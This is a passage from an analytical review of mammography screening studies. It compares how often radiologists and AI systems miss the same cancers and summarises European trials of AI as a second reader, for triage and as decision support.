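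It is unknown whether radiologists loaf. None of the mammography studies above compared the same reader working alone and as one of two. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision, but differences between centres could explain their data equally well.

### Seniority, surroundings and training

Other explanations for shared mistakes are plausible but have less evidence. Deference to seniority comes up repeatedly in interviews with hospital staff. *Double checking medicines*, an interview study, found it to be one of four main themes, alongside reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, also note that junior nurses might hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. Interviews can show that staff believe this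 happens, but they don't measure how many errors it lets through. In English screening, deference to rank is a less obvious explanation for copying, because second readers performed somewhat better than first readers and may often have been more senior.

Two checkers may also fail together because they work in the same conditions. Pfeiffer (2020) argues that noise or a confusing drug label can mislead both people, even if they check independently. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it anyway. Shared conditions could explain this, but so could deference, haste or a second nurse who had been led to expect a particular answer.

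Shared training is the explanation that would matter most to anyone hoping that a different kind of reader makes different mistakes. All the English readers hold the same accreditation, take the same annual test and review their results against their peers', and the two who read a given mammogram work at the same centre. This probably teaches them to look for the same signs, but no study here compared pairs who trained together with pairs who trained apart, so the size of the effect is unknown.

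Readers with common training still differ. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that they vary in their recall thresholds and in which kinds of abnormality they detect well. Quinn and colleagues found that agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates, apparently because each recalled different additional women. English guidelines try to use such differences by recommending that centres pair inexperienced readers with experienced ones, and readers who recall many women with readers who recall few, but busy screening units find this hard to arrange.

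## Do radiologists and AI miss the same cancers when neither sees the other's answer?

There are reasons to expect an AI system to make different mistakes from a radiologist. It wasn't trained at the same centre or assessed by the same annual test, and most systems tested so far judge a mammogram without the woman's earlier ones, which radiologists use for comparison. But developers train these systems on diagnosed cancers, many of which radiologists found, so the systems could also miss the kinds of cancer that radiologists miss. ScreenPoint Medical also trained its Transpara system on earlier mammograms in which readers had overlooked a cancer, which should reduce this problem.

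### 115 cancers in Germany

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the AI software Transpara would find cancers that two radiologists had missed. The study enrolled 15,356 women at six sites of one German screening unit between August 2023 and February 2024. Two of the unit's ten radiologists read each mammogram independently, without seeing the AI result, and Transpara scored it from 1 to 10. A mammogram went to arbitration if either radiologist found it suspicious or Transpara gave it a 10. The two radiologists and a programme director, who could all see the AI result, then decided whether to recall the woman.

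Screening found 115 breast cancers. Because the researchers had each reader's separate verdict, they could work out what different combinations would have caught:

| Readers | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity | Women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 88 | 76.5% | 887 |
| AI | 102 | 88.7% | 1,223 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 91.3% | 1,403 |
| One radiologist and AI | 110 or 111 | 96.5% | 1,848 |
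| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 100% | 2,264 |

The researchers give both 110 and 111 for one radiologist paired with AI, presumably because they averaged over ten radiologists and rounded. The difference between this pair and two radiologists could be due to chance (p = 0.3).

These counts give a first estimate of the error correlations. The average radiologist missed 27 of the 115 cancers. If two radiologists' misses were unrelated, they would both have missed the same 6 or so, but they shared 10 misses, a correlation of 0.18. The AI missed 13, so it and a radiologist would have shared about 3 misses by chance. They shared 4 or 5, a correlation of 0.06 or 0.13. The AI's misses therefore seem less correlated with a radiologist's than a second radiologist's are, though one or two more shared misses would erase the difference.

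A bigger problem is that the study had no follow-up for interval cancers, so it counted only cancers that at least one of the three readers flagged. This makes both pairs look more independent than they were, and the effect is probably larger for the pair with AI. The study could count a cancer that both radiologists missed only if the AI caught it, and one that a radiologist and the AI missed only if the other radiologist caught it. The AI caught 89% of the known cancers, while the other radiologist caught about 77%.

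The number of missing cancers can be estimated. Lehnen and colleagues cite earlier German data in which the screening programme detected about 71% of cancers. If the 105 cancers that two radiologists flagged were 71% of the total, there were about 148 cancers, and all three readers missed 33 of them. Some of those 33 were probably invisible on the mammogram or had not started to grow. If only a quarter were visible, in line with the estimates for interval cancers, about 8 count as real misses. The correlations depend heavily on which of these cancers are included:

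| Cancers counted | Two radiologists | Radiologist and AI |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 found at screening | 0.18 | 0.06–0.13 |
| The 115 plus 8 that all three missed | 0.32 | 0.29–0.34 |
| The 115 plus 33 that all three missed | 0.52 | 0.55–0.58 |

Once the missing cancers are added, the AI's misses are no more independent of a radiologist's than a second radiologist's are. A radiologist paired with the AI still finds 5 or 6 more cancers than two radiologists do, because the AI is more sensitive. Another radiologist in the AI's place, with the same sensitivity and the usual correlation between human readers' misses, would have done about as well.

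The last row assumes that the AI flagged none of the 33, which may be wrong. Arbitrators decided not to recall 799 of the 1,223 women the AI flagged, and some of those 799 may have had cancer. Only follow-up can show how many such cancers an AI system flags.

False alarms are easier to compare. The totals in the first table imply that two radiologists both flagged about 300 women in whom screening found no cancer, compared with 42 expected by chance. A radiologist and the AI both flagged about 182, compared with 59 expected. The correlation is 0.34 between two radiologists and 0.14 between a radiologist and the AI, so the AI's false alarms overlapped less with a radiologist's than another radiologist's did. This is a drawback when a single flag sends a woman to arbitration. Replacing one radiologist with AI would have raised the number of women at arbitration from 1,403 to 1,848, though the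 number recalled would have barely changed (704 against 689).

### Cancers that surfaced later

In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023), Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues had the follow-up data that the German study lacked. They ran an AI system from the Korean company Lunit on 249,402 mammograms that Danish radiologists had read blind between 2014 and 2018. They counted all 2,033 cancers found at screening or as interval cancers within two years.

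Kühl and colleagues also addressed a second weakness of the German comparison. Transpara had flagged 38% more women than the average German radiologist, and a reader who flags more women will find more cancers. To avoid this, they set Lunit's operating threshold so that the AI and the first reader each found about 64% of the cancers. The two then flagged nearly the same share of women (3.0% and 2.8%), but 23% of the cancers were still found by one and missed by the other, which gives an error correlation of about 0.50.

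For the same cancers, the correlation between the two Danish radiologists was at most 0.61, because together they flagged at least 1,514 of them. The correlation was at least 0.53 if the second reader flagged about as many interval cancers as the first. As a partner for a radiologist, the AI was therefore only slightly more independent than a second radiologist.

The AI looks better on the same study's 558 interval cancers, of which it flagged 126 and first readers only 39. This is partly because when radiologists flag a cancer, doctors usually diagnose it after the recall, so it never counts as an interval cancer. The same definition works against the AI among the 1,475 cancers found at screening, of which it flagged 1,166 and first readers 1,252, so only the total across both groups is a fair comparison.

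Longer follow-up makes the AI look better. *AI as an independent second reader* (2025), a Dutch study by van Winkel, Peters and colleagues, applied Transpara to 42,236 mammograms and used a national registry to follow the women for four years. The registry recorded 291 cancers found at that screening, 102 interval cancers and 187 found later. Hall (2025) reports in *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* that one radiologist caught 46.9% of these 580 cancers, AI 48.6%, two radiologists 51.7%, and one radiologist with AI 60.2%. Adding AI to one radiologist raised sensitivity by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 5 for adding a second radiologist.

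However, the Dutch pair with AI recalled 2,112 women, while the two radiologists recalled 1,244, because the simulation recalled everyone whom either reader flagged. That is about 18 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. *AI as an independent second reader* concludes that the arrangement needs an effective arbitration process, but arbitrators would probably dismiss some of the cancers along with the false alarms.

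An English study also counted cancers found at the next screening round. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. Local databases often lack some interval cancers, so the researchers added known ones at random until each service's rate matched its officially reported rate. Of the 2,001 cancers, first readers caught 43.7% and the AI 54.1%. Specificity was 95.2% for first readers and 94.3% for the AI. The AI flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of those found at the next screen.

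Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second reader with AI. The new pair flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had flagged. Not every flag leads to a recall, and Warren and colleagues studied separately how many are upheld at arbitration. Human readers would have done 46% fewer readings before arbitration but 60% more at arbitration. At four of the five services the second reader could see the first reader's verdict, which might make the human readers look less independent than they would be if they couldn't see each other's verdicts. This probably matters little here, since English second readers don't seem to copy a colleague's decision not to flag a woman.

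The published figures allow rough estimates of the correlations in all three countries:

| Country | Cancers counted | Two radiologists | Radiologist and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Found at screening or within two years | 0.53–0.61 | 0.50 |
| Netherlands | Found within about four years | about 0.8 | 0.50 |
| England | Found up to and including the next screen | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |

The figures for pairs of radiologists in the Netherlands and England assume that second readers were about as sensitive as first readers, or slightly more so. The Dutch figure may also be too high, because the pair's sensitivity may have been measured after they had settled their disagreements. Even so, the estimates consistently show that radiologists and AI share many of their misses, but fewer than two radiologists do, and that the gap grows when researchers include cancers that took years to surface.

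### The right woman but the wrong spot

An AI system can flag a woman who has cancer without locating the cancer. Kelly and colleagues found that when Google's system flagged an interval cancer, its mark was in the correct breast 88% of the time but on the lesion only 58% of the time. If that holds for all the interval cancers, the system located about 15% of them, rather than the 25% it flagged. For cancers found at the next screen, it marked the lesion in 53% of the cases it flagged.

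Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, raise the same concern about Transpara. It flagged 24.7% of interval cancers, and first readers flagged 6.9%, in nearly the same group of Danish women that Kühl and colleagues studied. But they cite an earlier study in which an older version marked the correct place in only 58% of the flagged interval cancers that were at least faintly visible.

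An AI mark in the wrong place could still help if it leads to a recall and further tests reveal the tumour. More likely, the arbitrators look at the marked spot, see nothing suspicious and dismiss the case. Radiologists also sometimes flag the wrong spot, but the English readers had not marked lesions digitally, so Kelly and colleagues could not compare them with the AI on this.

These results help with the 33 missing German cancers. If Transpara flagged a quarter of them, its correlation with a radiologist falls to between 0.43 and 0.46, compared with 0.52 for two radiologists. If we count only flags in the right place, it found about 5, and the correlation is between 0.47 and 0.50. In either case, the AI is more independent than a second radiologist, but the difference is too small to matter much. Most of its value in the German data comes from its higher sensitivity.

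### Which tumours each of them misses

A programme could plan around the weaknesses of radiologists and AI systems if each tended to miss a known type of tumour. The German study seemed to find such a pattern. Ten of the 115 cancers were found only by the AI. One was a ductal carcinoma in situ, meaning cancer cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. All nine invasive ones were "Luminal-A-like", a slow-growing type that usually responds to hormone treatment, and at least four of them were lobular. Lobular cancers often spread in thin strands instead of forming a lump, which makes them hard to see. The AI flagged 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers in the study, and the average radiologist flagged 7.

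The AI's 13 misses were more varied and included four triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that the main targeted breast cancer drugs act on and tend to grow fast. The AI caught 8 of the 12 triple-negative cancers, and the average radiologist caught 10. Such a small difference could easily be due to chance, but a programme would be worse off if it found more slow-growing cancers and missed more aggressive ones.

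The Danish data include many more tumours but support only half of this pattern. Among more than 200 lobular cancers, Lunit's system flagged about as many as first readers did (119 against 118), and Transpara's small lead (128 against 117) could be due to chance. The data give more support to AI's weakness on aggressive tumours. Elhakim and colleagues studied 207 invasive cancers without oestrogen receptors, a group that includes the triple-negative ones. With its threshold set to match first readers' overall sensitivity, Transpara flagged 75 of them and first readers flagged 96. Lunit's system also flagged fewer than first readers in nearly the same group (85 against 94), though that difference could be due to chance.

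A human second reader seems to make up for this. When Elhakim and colleagues simulated replacing the first reader with Transpara and kept the second reader and arbitration, the simulated screening found 100 of those 207 cancers, compared with 102 under ordinary double reading. This is a good reason to keep one human reader on every mammogram.

The evidence on tumour size is contradictory. In Germany the AI caught 36 of 39 invasive cancers of up to 10 mm, while the average radiologist caught 28. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite in 26 cancers on which Lunit's system and human readers had disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, and the 11 that humans missed had a median of 21 mm.

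Fourteen radiologists then looked at all 26 cancers without knowing who had missed which. They saw no lesion in 29% of their readings of the AI-missed cancers, compared with 16% for the human-missed ones. They also rated the human-missed cancers "very likely" malignant more often, though that difference could be due to chance. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that radiologists had mostly overlooked something visible, while the AI had detected a lesion but scored it too low. This is reasonable, but 26 cancers are too few to establish it, and 10 of the 11 human-missed cancers came from a single hospital in Padua.

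Kühl and colleagues also found that Lunit's system was worse than first readers on cancers of up to 10 mm (62% against 69%) and better on those of 21–50 mm (57% against 46%). These comparisons are hard to interpret because the sizes are those at diagnosis, and an interval cancer of 30 mm may have been much smaller on the mammogram a year or more earlier. The Dutch study has the same problem. The cancers that only the AI flagged were larger than the average cancer found at screening, but they had longer to grow before diagnosis.

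Several of these results bear on overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that their slow-growing AI-only cancers raise this concern. The Dutch and English studies seem more reassuring, mainly because their cancers were eventually found without the AI's help. Some were found only at a later screen, though, so some may never have caused harm. The types of cancer found are weaker evidence. Allegretto, in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*, reports that 57 of the 61 interval and later cancers that the Dutch AI flagged were invasive by the time doctors found them. In England, 215 of the 231 cancers gained by using AI were "higher risk", but Kelly and colleagues put every invasive cancer in that category, so nine of the ten German AI-only cancers would have qualified too.

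### Cancers that are hard for both

If radiologists and AI share half or more of their variation in misses, some cancers must be difficult for both. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, looked for such cancers directly. They started with 729 cancers from Australian screening. In each case, two radiologists had read the woman's previous mammogram as normal. An expert panel reviewed those earlier mammograms and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to a recall.

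Two research models, which the team had adapted to Australian images, caught 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of cancers that radiologists had not missed. The models were about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer if two radiologists had also missed it. They also did worse on tumours that two experts had trouble locating consistently, even when told there was a cancer. So some cancers are harder for both radiologists and these models, but the models still caught most of what the radiologists had missed. Detection should be lower in a real screening programme, because half the women in the test set had cancer, and a threshold that works there may produce far too many false alarms in screening.

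In a Dutch experiment, *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), Verboom, Kroes and colleagues let an AI model decide alone on the mammograms it was confident about and sent the ones it was uncertain about to two radiologists. They used 41,469 mammograms, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists read 61.9% of the mammograms, and detection and recall stayed close to those of ordinary double reading. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that the AI did nearly as well as double reading on the mammograms where it was certain.

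The AI's uncertainty was therefore a useful sign of likely errors. If radiologists also make more mistakes on the mammograms where the AI is uncertain, then under this scheme they get the cases they read worst, and a second human reader would help most on those cases only if the two humans miss different cancers. Comparing radiologists' miss rates on mammograms where the AI was certain with those where it was uncertain would show whether they share this weakness, but with only 34 interval cancers, the comparison would be imprecise.

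Radiologists and AI differ partly because they see different evidence. Radiologists can compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which Google's system did not use, but at a woman's first screening there are no earlier ones. At these first screenings in the English study, first readers flagged 11.8% of women and the AI flagged 7.1%, while the AI found slightly more cancers (10.0 per 1,000 against 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance). At later screenings the AI again found more cancers, but it also flagged more women than the human readers did. An AI system that used earlier mammograms might be more accurate at later screenings, but it might also make more of the same mistakes as radiologists because it would be working from the same evidence.

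### Resetting the threshold

All these correlations depend on the AI's operating threshold, and a threshold chosen on old mammograms may not suit new ones. Kelly and colleagues found this when they connected Google's system to two London screening services, covering 12 sites, between November 2023 and February 2024. The AI read 9,266 women's mammograms without affecting their care.

The researchers had chosen the AI's flagging threshold using mammograms from around 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, aiming to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader. This met the target at the first service, where the AI then flagged 6.7% of women and first readers flagged 4.7%, but not at the second, where the AI still flagged 10.0% and first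 readers flagged 4.7%.

Newer X-ray machines were probably one cause. In the older English data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The radiologists had also changed, and now flagged fewer healthy women than in 2016. The AI still ranked mammograms by suspicion as well as before, according to a standard measure, but the old cut-off for flagging them was no longer right.

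This kind of problem shows up in recall rates within weeks, but missed cancers take years to appear. Raising the threshold makes the AI miss some cancers it would otherwise have flagged, possibly including some that a radiologist would also miss. The London researchers followed the women for only three months and found 73 cancers, so they could not tell how many the AI and the first reader had both missed at either setting.

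## What happened when screening programmes gave readings to AI?

In most comparisons of AI with radiologists, the AI read old mammograms. When it flagged a woman whom radiologists had cleared, nobody called her back, so the researchers had to guess what arbitration and further tests would have shown. Since 2021, several European programmes have let AI affect real screening decisions. Four of the resulting studies, ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC, gave the AI different roles, and only ScreenTrustCAD tested it as a second reader.

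### One radiologist and AI in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of ScreenTrustCAD, a study that ran at a Stockholm hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and Lunit's AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and the radiologists saw neither each other's verdict nor the AI's. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists, who could now see the AI's score and marks, discussed her case and decided whether to recall her.

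Since any reader's flag could lead to a recall, the researchers could count what each combination of readers would have found:

| Readers | Sent to arbitration | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,447 | 269 |

With AI in place of the second radiologist, the pair found 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged and missed 8 that only the second radiologist had flagged. The net gain of 11 cancers is 4%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%. The trial was designed to show only that the pair with AI would find at most 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists, which it easily did. The 15% margin was the gap in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists in earlier Swedish data.

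In all 19 cancers that only the AI flagged, its mark was on the tumour. This result is not directly comparable with the 58% that Google's system achieved on English interval cancers, because the 19 had already passed arbitration, which probably removes most misplaced marks.

A radiologist paired with AI sent 21% more women to arbitration than two radiologists did, but total recalls fell by 4%, from 1,629 to 1,556. For every 100,000 women screened, the hospital would need 100,000 fewer readings and 1,562 more arbitration discussions. Even if a discussion takes five times as long as a reading, the hospital would save the time of about 92,000 readings.

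AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists and recalled about half as many women. Two radiologists still discussed every woman it flagged, but nobody would have looked at the other 94% of mammograms. Adding the first radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers and recalled 680 more healthy women, or 45 for each extra cancer. Adding the AI to two radiologists found 19 more cancers and recalled 68 more healthy women.

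The "two radiologists" row differs slightly from ordinary double reading because the arbitrators also had the AI's information for those cases. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later found, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, that arbitrators recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by AI than of those flagged by radiologists, but that a larger share of the AI-flagged women they recalled had cancer.

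A bigger limitation is that the trial counted only cancers diagnosed within three months of the mammogram, so it left out any that all three readers missed. The researchers planned a 23-month follow-up, but it cannot show which arrangement leaves fewer interval cancers, because all three readers checked every woman's mammogram. If only the AI flagged a cancer and doctors treated it, the follow-up cannot show whether it would have become an interval cancer under ordinary double reading.

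### Choosing between one radiologist and two

MASAI avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, one radiologist read mammograms with a Transpara score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. According to Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's marks only for scores of 8 or more, and they recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

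For most women, then, the AI removed the second reader rather than acting as one. This cut the reading workload by 44%, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). The cut would have been about 50% if only one radiologist had read each mammogram.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomised 105,934 women and followed them for up to two years after screening.

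| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether interval cancers would increase, and the researchers tested it with a non-inferiority design. In such a trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new arrangement may be and still be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. MASAI's margin was 20%. At the control group's rate, that would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

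The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20, AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The result makes an increase of more than about 18% unlikely, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, despite headlines such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. If the two arrangements were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range equivalent to between 7 fewer and 3 more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

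Whether a 20% margin is acceptable is a value judgment. A programme that can't find enough radiologists might accept a small risk of more interval cancers in return for 44% less reading, while a well-staffed one has less reason to do so.

The evidence that sensitivity improved is stronger (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret, because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, whether or not finding it helped the woman. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the extra cancers found with AI would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screen, and those women benefited from an earlier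 diagnosis, but others might never have caused harm.

*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which screening with AI found 244 cancers and ordinary double reading found 203. Of the 41 extra cancers, 22 were in situ. Many in situ cancers never spread, so the result gives some reason to worry that AI leads to more diagnoses of harmless cancers.

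The interval cancers are more reassuring. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48), and fewer of types other than the slow-growing luminal A (43 against 59). If the extra cancers found with AI were mainly harmless, we would not expect the number of dangerous interval cancers to fall. But the researchers reported these counts only descriptively, and none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance.

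MASAI combined triage with decision support, so the effects of the two can't be separated in its results. The trial also covered one screening round, and its researchers said that it "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI", according to AJMC, a health-care news outlet. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience.

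### A prompt after the radiologist has decided

PRAIM, the largest of the four studies, covered 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*). Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each radiologist could choose whether to use viewing software with AI. The software came from the German company Vara, some of whose staff co-wrote the study.

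The viewer tagged the least suspicious mammograms, nearly 60% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided what the company calls a safety net. If a radiologist read one of these as normal, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The alert came only after the first decision, so the radiologist still had to look at the mammogram without help.

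The safety net appeared for 2,233 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the benefit when they write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, because another radiologist also read each mammogram and might have flagged some of the cancers.

A more serious problem with the main comparison is that mammograms more likely to show cancer tended to end up in the control group. The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the AI viewer, and in the control group if neither had. But radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they chose their software. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer, where they could go through them quickly, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. That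 software had features that helped with suspicious cases, and colleagues' annotations were easier to display at arbitration when everyone used the same viewer.

The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They reweighted the data to compare mammograms with similar AI tags that the same pairs of radiologists might have read either way. This made a big difference:

| | AI group | Control group | Difference |
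|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

More than half of the gain in detection comes from the adjustment. This is plausible because the selection worked against the AI group. The adjustment also lowered the AI group's recall rate, which is more surprising. That group had more than its share of mammograms tagged "normal", so correcting for the tags should have raised the rate. The fall must come mainly from differences between radiologists, presumably because those who used the AI viewer most also recalled more women in general. A check with a made-up intervention found no remaining bias, though its margin of error was about 11 percentage points in either direction. PRAIM is good evidence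 that this kind of support helps radiologists find more cancers, but the claim that it does so without more recalls depends much more on the statistical model.

More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, as in MASAI's interim analysis. After adjustment, the AI group had 0.6 more in situ cancers and 0.4 more invasive cancers per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers, taken by itself, could be due to chance. Without data on interval cancers, it is impossible to tell how many of the extra diagnoses helped the women.

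Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI group. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had rated just as unsuspicious, nearly twice the rate. The recall rate for these mammograms was slightly higher in the AI group (1.2%) than in the control group (1.1%), which doesn't fit well with the possible explanation that the tag made radiologists less alert. Reader experiments are a better way to find out how radiologists react to an AI's rating.

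Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Radiologists would have done 57% fewer readings, the adjusted recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's, and the detection rate would still have been 17% above it. The calculation could only subtract cancers that radiologists found in tagged mammograms, so it leaves out any that both they and the AI missed.

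### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

AITIC, a Spanish study, tested a more radical kind of triage in Córdoba between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, mammograms that Transpara rated as low risk were counted as normal without a human reading. Two radiologists read the rest, roughly a third, with AI support. Allegretto summarises the results for 31,301 women in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

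Compared with ordinary double reading, the AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. The increase in recalls was within the margin the researchers had set in advance.

In a study of this size, chance could normally explain a difference of about 31 cancers. The reported p-value below 0.001 makes sense only if the researchers applied both strategies to the same mammograms. If so, radiologists also read the low-risk mammograms as part of ordinary double reading, and no woman in the study depended on the AI alone. This is a sensible way to test the strategy, but women would lose that protection if a programme adopted the strategy.

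The extra cancers came from the third of mammograms that radiologists read with AI support, since the strategy can only lose cancers among those the AI cleared. The gain was confined to ordinary two-dimensional mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image, neither detection nor recall changed much.

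This strategy removes both human readers for nearly two thirds of women. For them, error correlation between readers is irrelevant, and no human reader can catch a cancer if the AI gives the mammogram a low score. The strategy is therefore safe only if very few cancers get low scores. PRAIM suggests that few do, since the AI had rated the mammogram "normal" for only 45 of the 2,881 cancers found, but that figure again excludes cancers that everyone missed.

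### Which arrangement works best?

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies and compared three ways of using AI. A ratio of 1 in their results means no change from conventional reading:

| Use of AI | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Decision support | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |

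On these figures, triage looks best. It found as many cancers with 11% fewer recalls, and in most studies it cut initial readings by 44–70%. Decision support has the highest ratio for cancers found, but this estimate comes from only two studies and is very uncertain. Decision support also saves no readings, because radiologists still read everything they read before.

Using AI as an independent second reader halves the number of initial human readings but often adds a lot of arbitration work. In an Australian simulation, the share of women who needed arbitration rose from about 5% to 20%. Sossavi and colleagues list a 21% fall in arbitration for ScreenTrustCAD, which would make it an exception, but the trial's own counts show a 21% rise. Triage avoids most of the extra arbitration because mammograms with only one reader, or none, produce fewer disagreements.

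The comparison probably makes triage look better than it is and AI as a second reader look worse. Researchers in the triage studies chose thresholds that would preserve the programme's existing sensitivity, so it isn't surprising that sensitivity stayed about the same. Most of the second-reader studies were simulations on old mammograms, and they often had to rely on decisions human readers had made without the AI. Sossavi and colleagues cite later work showing that simulated arbitration underestimates both detection and recall.

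Three large simulations, one from Australia, one from Denmark and one from Britain and Hungary, found that a radiologist and AI would detect 4–9% fewer cancers than two radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, the one prospective test of AI as a second reader, doctors investigated the AI's flags, and a radiologist and AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists. That is better than the pooled average suggests, although the result comes from a single hospital.

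Of the 13 studies, only ScreenTrustCAD and MASAI were prospective. The search ended in January 2024, too early to include PRAIM, AITIC or MASAI's final results. None of the 13 randomly assigned women in the same programme to either AI as the second reader or triage.

### The trial that could settle it

A British trial called EDITH will make that comparison. Recruitment began at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a November report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will invite nearly 700,000 women.

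The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), sets out three arms:

- In the control arm, two human readers judge each mammogram, as now.
- In the second-reader arm, one human reads the mammogram and AI then takes the place of the second reader.
- In the triage arm, AI scores the mammogram first. One human reads it if the score is low and two read it if the score is high, and they can see the AI's decision. Mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration.

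The researchers will randomly assign whole clinic days to the three arms. They will also randomly assign each centre one approved AI system, so the results, unlike MASAI's, won't depend on a single product. Humans will make the final decision in every disputed case.

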